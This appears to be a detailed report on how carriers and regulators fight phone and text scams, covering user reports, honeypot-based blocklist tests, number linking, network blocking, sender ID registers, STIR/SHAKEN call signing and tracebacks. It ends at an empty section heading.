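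The chance that someone reports a scam depends heavily on how many people it reaches. With one recipient in 500 reporting, someone will almost certainly report a text sent to 10,000 people. A number that calls 300 people has about a 45% chance of being reported, and one that calls ten has a 2% chance. Reporting therefore works far better against mass texts than against the call Helen received, from a man who already had her name and card details and may have called only a few people from that number.

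### Testing a list of reported numbers

A carrier can block texts by their content only if it can read them. For calls, the simplest use of reports is a blocklist of reported numbers. Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024), in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, tested how many unwanted calls such a list could stop.

One study compared the phone numbers of callers to two honeypots with 13.7 million complaints made to the FTC from February 2020 to May 2024. These honeypots are sets of unused phone lines kept to record unsolicited calls, so almost every call to them is either unsolicited or a wrong number. The first, the Robocall Observatory, received about 10 million calls between April 2019 and May 2024. It answered some of them with "Hello" and recorded up to a minute. The second, a commercial honeypot called RRAPTOR, received about 949,000 calls in the first five months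 of 2024 and played recorded phrases to keep callers talking. The study used the same data to examine call signing and enforcement.

The blocklist test measured the share of calls to a honeypot that came from numbers that appeared in one source.

| Source of the blocklist | Share of calls to the Robocall Observatory | Share of calls to RRAPTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FTC | 21.1% | 12.1% |
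| The other honeypot | 16.3% | 9.8% |
| The same honeypot | 55.3% | 42.6% |

In their text, Prasad and colleagues assign the two figures in the last row to the opposite honeypots, but the order shown here follows from their counts of calls and distinct numbers.

The figures for FTC complaints are upper bounds, and a real list might stop far fewer calls. The test ignores timing. If a number called the honeypot on Monday and someone complained about it on Thursday, the test counts Monday's call as blocked, although no list could have contained the number by then. When a number appeared in both sources, the honeypot had usually recorded it first. The test also assumes that one complaint is enough to block a number and that every carrier applies the list at once.

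The last row shows the most calls a list could block if it were built from calls to the same lines it protects. Such a list blocks every call from a number after the first, but it still misses about half the calls, because they come from numbers that have not called those lines before. A list compiled elsewhere does much worse. In the months when both honeypots were running, only 3% of the numbers that called RRAPTOR also called the Robocall Observatory. Each source records a small sample of a huge and constantly changing pool of numbers.

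These percentages cover all unsolicited calls, including legal telemarketing and silent calls, so they don't show what share of scam calls a list would stop. That share could well be lower, since scammers have more reason than legal telemarketers to keep changing their numbers.

Commsrisk's *Academics Find Reduction in US Robocalls but Spammers Have Adapted to STIR/SHAKEN*, a trade website's commentary on the study, argues that Western regulators should run honeypots instead of relying on complaints, and praises India for making them mandatory. Honeypots would shorten the delay, and because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, they help regulators measure unwanted calls independently of complaints. But a honeypot records only callers who dial more or less blindly. Helen's caller rang her because she had typed her number into his fake website, and a honeypot would get such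 a call only if investigators entered its number there.

Callers can also hide from a honeypot by waiting for a reply before saying anything revealing. The Robocall Observatory, which only said "Hello", got a usable amount of audio from 42% of the calls it recorded, compared with 67% for RRAPTOR. Prasad and colleagues expect calls that respond to the listener to become more common because of generative AI.

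### Linking reported numbers to unreported ones

The usual reply to these results is that a blocklist can also include numbers nobody has reported. A gang's numbers often share signs that connect them, so one confirmed report can expose the rest. Truecaller has used this approach since March 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Truecaller blocks fraud rings with new scam system*). Its software combines user reports with AI models to find groups of numbers controlled by one operation, and when it confirms that one number is fraudulent, it flags the others too. The company says the system does not use the content of calls or messages.

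Truecaller reports that a typical ring has about 26 numbers and the largest has almost 45,000, across several countries. It says it now blocks 115 million fraudulent calls and messages a week, up from 60 million before the change, and has found nearly half a million fraudulent numbers that its earlier methods missed.

If linking works, it greatly increases coverage. Suppose each number in a ring of 26 has a 10% chance of attracting a report. A plain blocklist would catch about 10% of the numbers. With perfect linking, one report is enough to catch the whole ring, and the chance of getting at least one is about 94%. If each number has only a 2% chance, perfect linking still raises coverage to about 41%. Linking also shortens the delay, because the software can flag some numbers before scammers have used them to call anyone.

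These figures come from a company with a product to promote, and nobody outside it has published a test like that of Prasad and colleagues. The rise in weekly blocks could partly reflect more users or more scam calls, and it doesn't show that people lost less money.

Errors are the bigger worry, because a wrong link blocks a number that nobody has complained about. If one in a thousand of the 45,000 numbers in the largest ring belonged to innocent people, blocking the ring would have cut 45 innocent people off from Truecaller's users at once. The company says it has seen no perceptible increase in false alarms. But people whose calls go unanswered may never learn why, so complaints to Truecaller probably understate its mistakes.

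The honeypot study offers some independent evidence on linking. Prasad and colleagues grouped calls that played the same recording, whatever number they came from, and checked how many of these campaigns had reached both honeypots, RRAPTOR and the Robocall Observatory. A blocklist of numbers from the Observatory had matched 9.8% of the calls to RRAPTOR. Matching by what callers said connected 18% of RRAPTOR's grouped calls to the Observatory, and 33% when the researchers allowed for calls that start with the same script and then wait for a reply. In the other direction, the share rose only from 16.3% to between 17% and 21%. The two methods count somewhat different sets of calls, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that linking helps by less than the Truecaller figures might suggest.

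### Missing reports and wrong ones

Scamwatch estimates that around one in three scams goes unreported. This can hardly include every scam call and text, since people delete or ignore most of them, and it is probably more accurate for scams in which somebody lost money. People report only a tiny share of unwanted calls in general. The FTC received about 8,800 complaints a day, or some 264,000 a month, in the period that Prasad and colleagues studied. Truecaller estimates that Americans received 2.7 billion unwanted calls a month in the year to September 2026. The periods differ and Truecaller's figure is a company estimate, but together the figures imply roughly one complaint for every 10,000 calls.

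Of the 202,943 reports that reached Australia's anti-scam centre through the banks' exchange in 2025, 98% came from people who had lost money, compared with 14% of reports to Scamwatch. Most people who report to Scamwatch saw through the scam, so their reports may arrive while the gang is still looking for victims, which makes them especially useful for blocking.

A falling number of reports is therefore hard to interpret. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026) records 45,816 Scamwatch reports in the first quarter of 2026, down 17.8% from a year earlier. Australians may have encountered fewer scams, reported them elsewhere or stopped reporting them.

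Many reported texts are not malicious. According to CERT Polska, 28% of the texts people forwarded in Poland in 2025 were malicious, and only 16% were in April 2026. Blocking every reported text would mostly have blocked messages that were legitimate or merely unwanted. Telstra allows for the possibility that customers will report large numbers of genuine texts from a company, and when they do, it tells the company without identifying the customers.

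Spoofing causes a worse error. When a scam call displays a plumber's number, people who get the call will report the plumber, and blocklisting the number then harms an innocent business as much as cancelling it would.

People could also file false reports deliberately, for instance to silence a competitor. A system can make this harder by requiring reports from several unconnected people, or by giving more weight to people whose earlier reports proved correct. But waiting for more reports lets the scam spread. In the worked example, acting on one report instead of five would keep the text from reaching 2,000 people. A human check protects against both mistaken and malicious reports, but it also adds delay.

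Britain's new rules include a way for mobile users to appeal when a provider blocks a number or a text, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Introduce New UK Rules to Tackle Mobile Messaging Scams* (2026). Appeals are less useful to people who don't know they have been blocked, such as a plumber who notices only that business has slowed.

### Privacy and state reporting apps

Someone who forwards a text to 7726 chooses to share that one message. A reporting app can collect much more, depending on its permissions. When the app belongs to the state, people have to trust the government to use it only against scams.

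China's National Anti-Fraud Centre app, which the Ministry of Public Security released in 2021, lets people report scams and warns them about suspicious calls, texts and apps. Local officials pressed residents to install it. In September 2021 the Financial Times reported that police had used it to identify and question people who had visited foreign financial news sites. Such use gives people a good reason not to install the app, even if they are worried about scams.

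In India the dispute was about making a reporting app compulsory. The government's Sanchar Saathi app lets people report suspected fraud, block a stolen phone and see which mobile connections are registered in their name. In late November 2025 the telecoms ministry ordered manufacturers to preinstall it on new phones and ensure that users could not disable its functions. Opposition politicians and digital rights groups said this could enable surveillance. The minister responded that anyone could delete the app, which seemed to contradict the order.

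The government had a real argument for preinstalling the app on every phone. One of the main obstacles to reporting is that most people never install a tool for it, and the people least likely to do so may be among those most at risk. But the order went further than this argument required, because a preinstalled app that owners could delete, and that sent only what they chose to report, would have made reporting almost as easy. The ministry withdrew the order in early December 2025, within days of its becoming public, and the app remained available to anyone who wanted it.

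## Blocking calls and texts in carriers' networks

Most scam calls go unreported, and many reports arrive too late. Carriers can block some calls without a report because no genuine caller could be using the displayed number. Other blocking rules depend on judging who is probably calling. Those rules can stop more scams, but they also block more genuine calls.

### Impossible numbers and numbers that never call out

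Ofcom requires British carriers, where technically feasible, to block calls whose number is invalid, cannot be dialled or does not uniquely identify the caller. Calls to the emergency services are exempt. No customer can have a number with the wrong format or from an unused range, so blocking calls that show such numbers will affect few genuine callers, mostly firms with badly configured switchboards.

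Scammers can get round this check at no cost by displaying a real number, such as a plumber's. The call still breaks Ofcom's rule, but the carrier has no reason to block it.

The Do Not Originate list covers a few of the numbers that scammers would most like to forge, such as a bank helpline that only receives calls. It does not cover numbers that banks also use to call customers, or numbers that organisations never submitted. Helen's caller displayed an ordinary mobile number, so neither check would have stopped him.

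### Domestic numbers on calls from abroad

Landlines are fixed in one place, so if a call enters Britain from abroad showing a Leeds landline number, either somebody has forged the number or a firm is using it legitimately from overseas, for example through a foreign call centre. Since January 2025 Ofcom has expected carriers to block such calls, with a limited number of exceptions. Mobile News' *Ofcom Launches Six-Month Consultancy to Crack Down on International Scam Calls* reports that BT, one of Britain's biggest phone companies, was stopping a million calls a day within a month of introducing its own blocking measures.

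A gang can avoid the rule by calling from inside the country. The Home Office (2026) says investigators have identified over 700 addresses involved in phone scams in Birmingham, London, Oldham, Preston and Lancashire.

A call from abroad can also display a British mobile number, and carriers don't have to block it because the caller may be a tourist ringing home. One mobile network told Ofcom that in August 2025 its customers' roaming calls on 2G and 3G networks came to less than a fifth of the call minutes that its international carrier delivered with British mobile numbers.

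Some countries have closed this gap with a live check. When a call arrives from abroad showing a domestic mobile number, the carrier asks the operator that owns the number whether that phone is abroad. If it isn't, the number on the call is forged. Ofcom lists Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia among the countries that do this, and Ireland has a similar system. Since October 2023, Finland has required its carriers to block forged Finnish mobile numbers on calls from abroad, after a similar rule for landline numbers the year before.

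India switched on a central system of this kind in October 2024. The government said the system identified 13.5 million calls as forged in its first 24 hours, about 90% of all incoming international calls that showed Indian numbers. Ofcom's figures for Britain are similar. If incoming calls with British mobile numbers are six times as numerous as the known genuine ones, up to 83% could be forged, though some of these calls come from legitimate virtual numbers.

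Ofcom decided against a live check and chose to have carriers withhold unverified numbers instead. It argued that British carriers have no agreed standard for a live check and no trusted body to run it, and that some of the countries with one had fewer operators or licensed their gateway providers. According to ISPreview, Comms Council UK, which represents internet phone companies, objects that genuine travellers on older networks will appear as withheld callers with no way to get their number back. This is a good objection because many people ignore withheld numbers. But a live check would also harm some legitimate callers, because a virtual number has no phone whose location an operator could look up.

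### Calling patterns and AI

Carriers can also judge callers by how they dial. Simwood, a British phone company, says in its blog post *The Ministry of Messages* (2026) that it rejects over 5% of the calls on its network without examining what anyone says. It looks for invalid numbers, dialling patterns no human could produce, and callers who ring many dead numbers. Ringing many dead numbers suggests random dialling, because a legitimate caller such as a dentist's receptionist rings patients, nearly all of whom have working phones.

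Britain's major carriers together block around 1% of calls entering their networks, far below Simwood's 5%. Simwood may block more because it is stricter or because more of its traffic is bad.

These methods work best against callers who ring thousands of strangers, and less well against a caller like Helen's, who rang a few people whose numbers he knew were in use. They can also catch honest organisations that ring many people in a short time. Altwlkany and colleagues give school closure announcements as an example of automated calls that people want.

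AI software can combine many weak signals of a scam, such as how often a number calls, how long its calls last and how soon people hang up. The mobile operator O2 made its AI protection against scam calls free to all its customers at the end of October 2026, after a trial earlier in the autumn (Jackson, 2026, *O2 UK deploys free AI-powered scam call protection for all customers*). O2's head of fraud prevention says it now blocks 3 million scam calls a week, but that figure counts calls the software judged to be scams and doesn't show how many it got wrong.

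Analysing what callers say is harder, since carriers don't normally listen to calls, but software on the phone can do it. Google offers a feature on some Android phones that analyses a conversation with an unknown caller and warns the user if it sounds like a scam, without sending the audio to Google. Helen might have received such a warning when the man told her to move her money. But by then she had begun to trust him, and a genuine call from a bank's fraud department uses many of the same words.

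South Korea has put more emphasis on speed. Since November 2025, its police have been able to get carriers to suspend a reported number within about ten minutes, initially for a week, while investigators look into it. Previously, a suspension could take days. Suspending numbers before investigating suits the pace of phone scams, and the time limit reduces the harm to innocent owners. This approach still works poorly against forged numbers, because it cuts off the number's real owner instead of the scammer.

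### Filtering texts by content

An operator can read ordinary texts and search them for links, phone numbers and phrases that scammers use. British operators have done this voluntarily and unevenly. Ofcom found that at least one small mobile company had no blocking tool and that some operators did not filter business texts, so millions reached customers unchecked. Limits on how many texts one SIM can send ranged from about 100 an hour to tens of thousands a month. Some companies had no limit, and others let a SIM keep sending while staff investigated.

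VodafoneThree, a mobile network, told Ofcom that scam texts sent from its SIMs fell from 1.4 million a day to 20,000 after it installed an effective filter. It has since worked with Barclays and other banks on a trial of filter rules for texts aimed at the banks' customers. Mobile News' *VodafoneThree blocks two million bank scam texts in anti-fraud trial* reports that the trial blocked over two million texts in its first year and raised the number of scam texts blocked on the network by around 25%.

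Ofcom will require operators to block texts containing known scam links and numbers from 18 January 2027 for texts between individuals and from 15 July 2027 for business texts. Operators may also look for suspicious wording such as "Hi Mum", but they don't have to. A gang can get round a list of known links by using a new link for each batch of texts, and wording filters make more mistakes.

Simwood accepts the duty to block numbers that send scams, but it objects to searching the content of private messages, because a company has to scan every text to find a link in one. Ofcom agrees that the measure may interfere with privacy but defends it as narrow, because the software compares links and numbers with a list and nobody has to read the message. This is much less intrusive than software that interprets what people write, but the rules allow operators to use that too.

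### Registers of sender names

Helen's text would have got past a link filter if she was among the first to receive it. Operators could also try to stop it by checking the name at the top. A sender ID registry lists the organisations allowed to send texts under a given name, and operators label or block texts sent under unregistered names. ISPreview's *Ofcom Rejected More Effective Method of Blocking UK Messaging Scams* (2026) identifies five countries that require registration: Spain, Ireland, India, Singapore and Australia. In India, businesses must also register templates for the wording of their texts, which makes a stolen account less useful to a scammer.

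The best-known result is from Singapore, where the regulator, IMDA, set up its register in March 2022. It reports that scams by text fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. That first quarter was probably unusual, because in December 2021 scammers sent texts that appeared among the genuine messages of OCBC, one of the country's largest banks. Nearly 800 customers lost about S$13.7 million, much of it that month.

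The starting quarter also seems to have been abnormal, judging by IMDA's own figures. Texts accounted for about 8% of scam reports in the second quarter of 2022 and 10% in 2021 as a whole. If the total number of reports was similar in both quarters, texts must have accounted for about 22% in the starting quarter for a 64% fall to leave them at 8%. That is more than twice the average for 2021. Compared with that average, the share fell by only a fifth.

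Singapore's banks also stopped putting clickable links in texts to customers in early 2022, when the register was still voluntary. Operators began labelling unregistered senders "Likely-SCAM" only on 31 January 2023. ISPreview credits labelling for the 64% fall, which happened before labelling began.

In Australia, labelling began on 1 July 2026. Phone companies replace an unregistered name with "Unverified" and group all such texts in one thread, so a forged text can no longer appear beneath a bank's real ones. According to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register fact sheet* (2025), phone companies must check that a customer has a legitimate reason to use a name, such as a matching business name or trademark. Phone companies that break the rules face penalties of up to A$250,000 per contravention (ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026)).

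The "Unverified" label is useful only if few genuine texts carry it, because people will learn to ignore it if it also appears on texts from their dentist and parcel firm. Registration sped up as the deadline approached, from 3,648 names at the end of March to over 17,000 in June, according to ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026). The same document puts Australians' losses to text scams in the previous year at nearly A$18 million. The register covers only names, and texts from ordinary phone numbers need no registration, according to *SMS Regulations Australia*, a customer guide from the texting company Smstools. The register therefore does not affect "Hi Mum" texts.

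Ireland planned to switch from labelling suspected scam texts to blocking them on 3 October 2025, but postponed the change. Some of the aggregators that deliver business texts still had technical problems, and the data from industry was incomplete or badly formatted. The regulator's staff could not tell how many genuine texts were being labelled "Likely Scam", according to internal documents described in The Irish Times' *ComReg dropped plan to block scam mesages amid false positives* (2025). They thought it better for people to receive a wrongly labelled text than not to receive it, which was sensible when nobody had measured how many genuine texts would be blocked. But the delay also meant that scam texts kept arriving, and the same documents estimated that text scams cost the country around €115 million a year.

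Britain has only a voluntary register of sender names for texts, run by an industry body, the Mobile Ecosystem Forum. Brands pay to join, and the register holds over 700 protected names and a blocklist of more than 3,750 unauthorised variants. Ofcom accepts that a compulsory register could work, but thinks it can get the same result more cheaply by making messaging companies check each customer's chosen name. BT had called a register expensive and burdensome. Australia's register reportedly costs less than 1% of the industry's annual revenue.

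A small Ofcom study suggests that a list of protected brands would miss most scam texts that use a sender name. In a sample of 4,000 reports to 7726, Ofcom found 137 such texts. About 30% seemed to impersonate a real brand, while around 65% used a made-up or obscure business name. A compulsory register would also expose the made-up names, because nobody would have registered them. Ofcom's approach relies on messaging companies to notice bogus names, but Ofcom found that many smaller companies don't check their customers properly.

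### Messages that never pass through a carrier's filter

Carriers cannot filter WhatsApp messages or Apple's iMessages, because the apps send them as encrypted data. iMessages arrive in the same app as ordinary texts, so many users won't know which kind they are reading. The legal position of RCS, a newer standard for texts sent over the internet, is uncertain in Britain, where Ofcom leaves each operator to work out whether its version counts as a phone service or an online one.

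Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the companies behind messaging apps must assess the risk of fraud on their services. Ofcom also recommends that large platforms give bodies such as the Metropolitan Police a dedicated channel for reporting fraud. But its 2025 proposal that platforms use software to detect fraud excluded private messages. VodafoneThree and the Mobile Ecosystem Forum argued that the new text rules should cover every messaging service. Ofcom replied that it has other powers over the apps. It does, but nobody is currently required under those powers to block a scam message before it reaches the victim.

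SMS blasters, the false base stations that bypass operators' filters, also bypass sender registers. Some are small enough to fit in a car. Nearby phones connect to a blaster because the old 2G standard does not require a network to prove its identity. The blaster then sends those phones texts under any sender name the gang chooses.

To stop an SMS blaster, authorities mostly have to find the transmitter. If customers report a text that their carrier has no record of delivering, the carrier has good reason to suspect a blaster near them. A gang that uses one must be within range of its victims, which makes arrest more practical than it is for a caller in another country. In 2025 a London court jailed a man who had driven around the city with a blaster in his car. Ofcom says it is working on the problem with law enforcement and other agencies.

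Many Android phones let the owner turn off 2G, and spam filters that run on the phone can still examine a blaster's texts. Closing the real 2G networks would not be enough by itself, because a phone that accepts 2G could still connect to a fake station.

### Counts of blocked calls and texts

The Home Office said on 25 November 2026 that government and mobile networks had blocked over a billion scam calls and messages in the past year. That total is hard to reconcile with other British figures. Mobile UK, the networks' trade body, told Ofcom that operators blocked more than 1.4 billion scam texts in 2025, without counting calls. Ofcom estimates at least 600 million texts a year, based on the first three months of 2025.

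The table lists these alongside figures from elsewhere. The Australian figures come from ACMA (2026), ACMA's previous quarterly report and the Australian Government's *Over one billion telco scams blocked last year*. Altwlkany and colleagues collected the figures for China and SK Telecom, South Korea's largest carrier.

| Where and when | Calls blocked | Texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| UK, year to November 2026 (Home Office) | Over 1 billion, calls and texts together | |
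| UK, 2025 (Mobile UK) | Not given | Over 1.4 billion |
| UK, annual rate in early 2025 (Ofcom) | Not given | At least 600 million |
| Australia, April to June 2023 | 256 million | 85 million |
| Australia, October to December 2025 | 109.9 million | 41.1 million |
| Australia, January to March 2026 | 109.3 million | 45.2 million |
| China, 2023 | 2.75 billion | 2.28 billion |
| South Korea, SK Telecom only, 2025 | 250 million, including spam | Not given |

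These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking countries, because carriers decide for themselves what counts as a scam, and SK Telecom includes ordinary spam. A high count can mean good filters, many scams or a loose definition.

Australia's figures are more useful because the same body has collected them for years, but they are still ambiguous. In 2023 the government cited the 256 million as evidence that its rules were effective. By early 2026 the quarterly count of blocked calls had fallen by 57%, which could also be good news if scammers had given up on Australian phones, but could equally mean that they had learned to get past the filters. Complaints to ACMA favour the first explanation. The regulator received 2,772 complaints about scam calls in the year to June 2024, 1,281 the next year and 790 in the nine months after that. But these numbers are small, and Australians can complain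 elsewhere.

A better measure is how many scam calls and texts still get through. Ofcom estimates that around 100 million suspicious texts reach British phones each year, the same as its estimate of reports to 7726. The true figure is uncertain, since many people don't report scam texts and some reports are about ordinary marketing. When Ofcom asked the same survey question about calls in 2022 and 2026, the share of landline users who said they had received a suspicious call in the past three months fell from 53% to 39%, and the share of mobile users fell from 40% to 32%. Blocking plausibly explains at least part of the decline, but people may also have become quicker to ignore unknown numbers without finding out who was calling. The survey figures don't measure how much money people lost.

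### Callers and texts blocked by mistake

Even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes when it handles a billion calls. If 1% of those calls are scams, and the filter blocks 80% of the scams and 0.1% of the genuine calls, it blocks 8 million scam calls and 990,000 genuine ones. Together, these make up about 0.9% of all calls, close to the share that Britain's major carriers block. About one in nine blocked calls is genuine. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

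| Assumption changed | Scam calls blocked | Genuine calls blocked | Genuine share of blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 million | 990,000 | 11% |
| Only 0.1% of calls are scams | 800,000 | 999,000 | 56% |
| 5% of calls are scams | 40 million | 950,000 | 2% |
| The filter stops 0.01% of genuine calls | 8 million | 99,000 | 1% |

As scams become rarer, genuine calls make up a larger share of the calls a filter blocks. A carrier that drives scammers away should therefore loosen its filter, or at least recheck it.

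A company that advertises a 0.1% error rate may instead mean that 0.1% of the calls it blocks are genuine. At that rate, the Home Office's billion blocked calls and texts would include a million mistakes a year, or roughly one for every 70 people in the country. At the 11% in the first row of the table, they would include 110 million. Some callers would also be affected more than others. If a filter wrongly flags a hospital's switchboard, it may stop every call from that hospital to one network's customers.

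Published error rates are scarce and unreliable. In May 2026 Ofcom asked British providers how often they blocked genuine texts by mistake. Answers ranged from never to just over once a month, with higher rates for at least one company that also blocks texts based on their wording. Operators were blocking about 50 million texts a month in early 2025, so a handful of mistakes a month would mean an error rate of one in several million, which is implausibly low. Ofcom acknowledges in a footnote that the figures came largely from complaints and that no provider measures its mistakes precisely.

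Ofcom nevertheless relied on this evidence when it dropped a plan to make operators tell senders that they had blocked a text. It argued that mistakes are very rare, so nearly all the notices would go to scammers and help them adjust. Sending the notices would also cost money. Simwood, which generally dislikes the new rules, takes the concern about tipping off scammers seriously. But it rightly finds it absurd to justify not telling people about a block by pointing out that they haven't complained, when they don't know about it. A gang can also buy a SIM on each network and text itself to see what arrives, which weakens the tipping-off argument. Ofcom even expects operators to explain to customers how to turn on delivery reports, which would give a scammer much the same information.

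Simwood gives an example in which the filter works as designed and still blocks a genuine text. A man texts his mother a phone number and warns her that it belongs to a scammer. The number is on the list, so the operator must block the warning. Ofcom foresaw this, but argues that the mother is safe anyway because operators will also block the scam text containing the number. But the filter would not stop the scammer from ringing her or writing to her on WhatsApp. Ofcom's guidance suggests that operators consider whether they can recognise such warnings, and that they might hold doubtful texts for review instead of deleting them, but it requires neither.

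The sender, the intended recipient or anyone else affected by a block can complain to any of the companies involved, so a customer does not need to know which one stopped the text. Operators must also look for mistakes themselves, and under the guidance they should not rely mainly on complaints. They do not have to deliver a text that they find was wrongly blocked, because Ofcom thinks a late message could confuse people.

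American rules on calls give the blocked caller more information. When a carrier blocks a call because its software judges it suspicious, the carrier must send back a signal that the call was blocked and provide a contact point where callers can dispute the decision. Scammers receive the signal too, but the FCC accepted this because it judged that honest callers needed the signal. As a compromise, Simwood tells its own customers which calls it has blocked for them but not how it chose them.

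## Verifying caller numbers and tracing calls to their source

A carrier that blocks a suspicious call is often guessing that the number displayed is false. The United States has tried to replace some of this guesswork with evidence by requiring carriers to vouch for the numbers their customers display. The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the technical standards behind it. The FCC introduced it under the TRACED Act and gave carriers until 30 June 2021 to adopt it, with extra time for some smaller ones.

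### How carriers sign and check a call

Suppose a US bank calls a customer. The bank's phone company, the originating carrier, writes a short statement containing the carrier's name, the number the bank is displaying and an attestation, which grades how much the carrier knows about the bank's right to that number. It signs the statement with a secret cryptographic key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with a link to its certificate. Any transit carriers pass the statement on. The customer's carrier follows the link and uses the public key in the certificate to check that the named carrier wrote the statement and that nobody has altered it. Its software can then use the result to help decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

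The certificate identifies the carrier. An industry body, the Governance Authority, sets the conditions for getting one, and eleven approved companies issue them. The conditions are mostly paperwork, such as a revenue form and a certification about measures against robocalls (automated calls). In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, the FCC criticizes the process for never examining whether the applicant is a legitimate business. The Governance Authority can also take away a carrier's right to certificates. Except in cases where the FCC had already acted, the Governance Authority has done so permanently only over unpaid fees and missing revenue data.

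There are three levels of attestation.

| Level | What the carrier states | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | The bank calls from a number that its phone company assigned to it |
| B | It put the call on the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the number | A firm gets its number from one company and places calls through another |
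| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | A gateway provider brings in a call from abroad |

Britain does not use this system, and it would have made little difference to Helen Marsh if it did. The gateway provider that received the call with the forged +447 number would have signed it with a C, as it would a call from a tourist ringing home over a foreign 2G network. Her operator would have learned which gateway let the call in, but not whether the number was false.

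### Why a valid signature can accompany a scam

An A-level attestation certifies the caller's right to use the number but not the purpose of the call. A gang that sets up a company and rents a number in its name can therefore get an A without anyone breaking the rules.

Carriers also give A's to callers who have no right to the number. The technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a legitimate right, and carriers earn money from the calls they accept. In the best-known case, the FCC found that Lingo Telecom, an American carrier, had given A's to 3,978 spoofed robocalls in which an AI-generated voice imitated then-President Joe Biden. Lingo had relied only on its customer's word about the numbers.

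The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. Giving a spoofed call an A is the worse error, because a B doesn't vouch for the number. TNS (2026), a company that analyses calls for American carriers, found that 17% of the calls it confirmed as spoofed in the first half of 2026 had an A.

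Carriers should easily avoid giving an A to calls from numbers that are not in use, because nobody can have a verified right to such a number. Yet according to TNS, in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and other carriers gave one to 57%. TNS's figure for the first half of 2026 is roughly 1.6%. That would be a great improvement if TNS counted the same way both times, but the size of the drop makes this doubtful.

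Calls with higher levels are still less likely to be robocalls. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026) reports that, across hundreds of phone companies that use its software, robocalls made up 1.9% of calls with an A, 6.4% of those with a B and 8.4% of those with a C. But among the ten companies whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls, 97.4% of signed calls had an A. An A from those ten companies is no evidence that a call is legitimate, so a receiving carrier should consider who signed the call as well as its level.

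Carriers also can't simply block every call graded below an A. By TransNexus's figures, 10,000 calls would include about 350 robocalls and 780 calls graded C. Blocking every C call would stop 66 of the robocalls and 714 other calls. Some callers have good reasons for a low grade. Convo, which provides interpreters for Deaf people's phone calls, told the FCC that its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C and that Convo had no affordable way to fix this.

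### Signatures that disappear on the way

STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, because older networks have nowhere to put the signed statement. If any carrier hands the call over through an older link, the signature is lost, even if the call returns to an internet network. A later carrier can sign the call again, but only with a C rating, because it doesn't know the caller.

Large carriers sign far more of their calls than small ones, mainly because many small and rural carriers still run older equipment, which they say they cannot afford to replace quickly. In 2025, 85% of the traffic between the seven largest carriers was signed, and 93% of that signed traffic had A-level attestation (TNS, 2026). Among smaller carriers, only 17.5% of traffic was signed. The shares barely changed in the first half of 2026, at about 85% for the largest carriers and 20% for the rest.

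Overall, TransNexus found that 48.8% of calls arrived with a signature in June 2026. The company told the FCC that the share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, so the June figure only returned it to about its October 2024 level.

Some of the loss may be deliberate. A carrier that serves scammers benefits from sending calls over an older link, because that removes its name from them. A group of trade bodies led by ACA International, which represents debt collectors, told the FCC that scammers' calls take these routes deliberately to avoid blocking. Debt collectors have an interest in blaming others for the blocking of automated calls. Innocently routing calls along the cheapest path would produce the same pattern, and nobody has published figures that separate the two causes.

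### Signatures on unsolicited calls

The two honeypots that Prasad and colleagues used to test blocklists also recorded whether each call was signed. The Robocall Observatory began recording this in November 2021, long before RRAPTOR's data starts, so the table also shows the Observatory's figures for 2024 alone.

| Attestation | Observatory, November 2021 to May 2024 | Observatory, 2024 only | RRAPTOR, 2024 |
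|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.4% | 51.2% | 44.3% |
| B | 21.6% | About 14% | 12.8% |
| C | 9.5% | About 14% | 24.5% |
| Unsigned | 38.5% | 20.7% | 18.4% |

Most of the apparent difference between the honeypots comes from timing. In the same months of 2024, about a fifth of the calls to each were unsigned and roughly half had A-level attestation. Prasad and colleagues conclude that robocallers have adapted to the call-signing system.

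The figures on unsolicited calls with an A-level attestation show that a signature cannot separate wanted calls from unwanted ones, which it was never able to do. They do not establish that scammers have beaten call signing, because a legal telemarketer calling from its own number should get an A, and nobody has worked out what share of the unsolicited calls with an A were fraudulent.

The researchers also report that bulk robocallers increasingly use genuine numbers. If callers have moved from forged numbers to rented ones, the system has achieved part of its purpose, because a carrier can cancel a rented number without cutting off a legitimate business whose number was forged. The benefit is small if the caller can rent another number the same day.

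### Following a call back to its source

A signature is also useful after the call, because it identifies a company that investigators can question. Without one, they need a traceback. Each carrier's records show only which company handed it the call, so investigators start with the victim's carrier, ask where the call came from, and put the same question to each earlier company until they reach the source.

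In the United States, the Industry Traceback Group handles traceback requests, and carriers must answer within 24 hours. Prasad and colleagues reported in 2024 that the group was conducting over 300 tracebacks a month and that a single one could still take several days. At 2026 volumes, that is about one traceback for every 14 million robocalls. One traced call can expose a campaign of thousands, so tracing even this small share is more useful than it looks. Signatures often shorten the process. ZipDX, which analyses illegal robocalls, told the FCC that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks.

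Tracebacks work best if a few carriers bring in most of the illegal calls. There is some evidence for this in ZipDX's data, where 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls. But finding such a carrier does not stop it. The National Consumer Law Center, an American consumer group, described a provider whose traffic other carriers kept accepting even though tracebacks had repeatedly identified it as a source of scam calls.

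The FCC's strongest sanction is to order all other carriers to stop accepting a provider's calls. On 13 November 2026 it did this to eight companies that had ignored several traceback requests, and gave the other carriers two days to comply, as Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports. This punishes companies for not answering, which is much easier to prove than knowingly helping scammers. It does not affect a company that answers every request promptly, even if it keeps serving the same customers.

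### What Project Point of No Entry achieved

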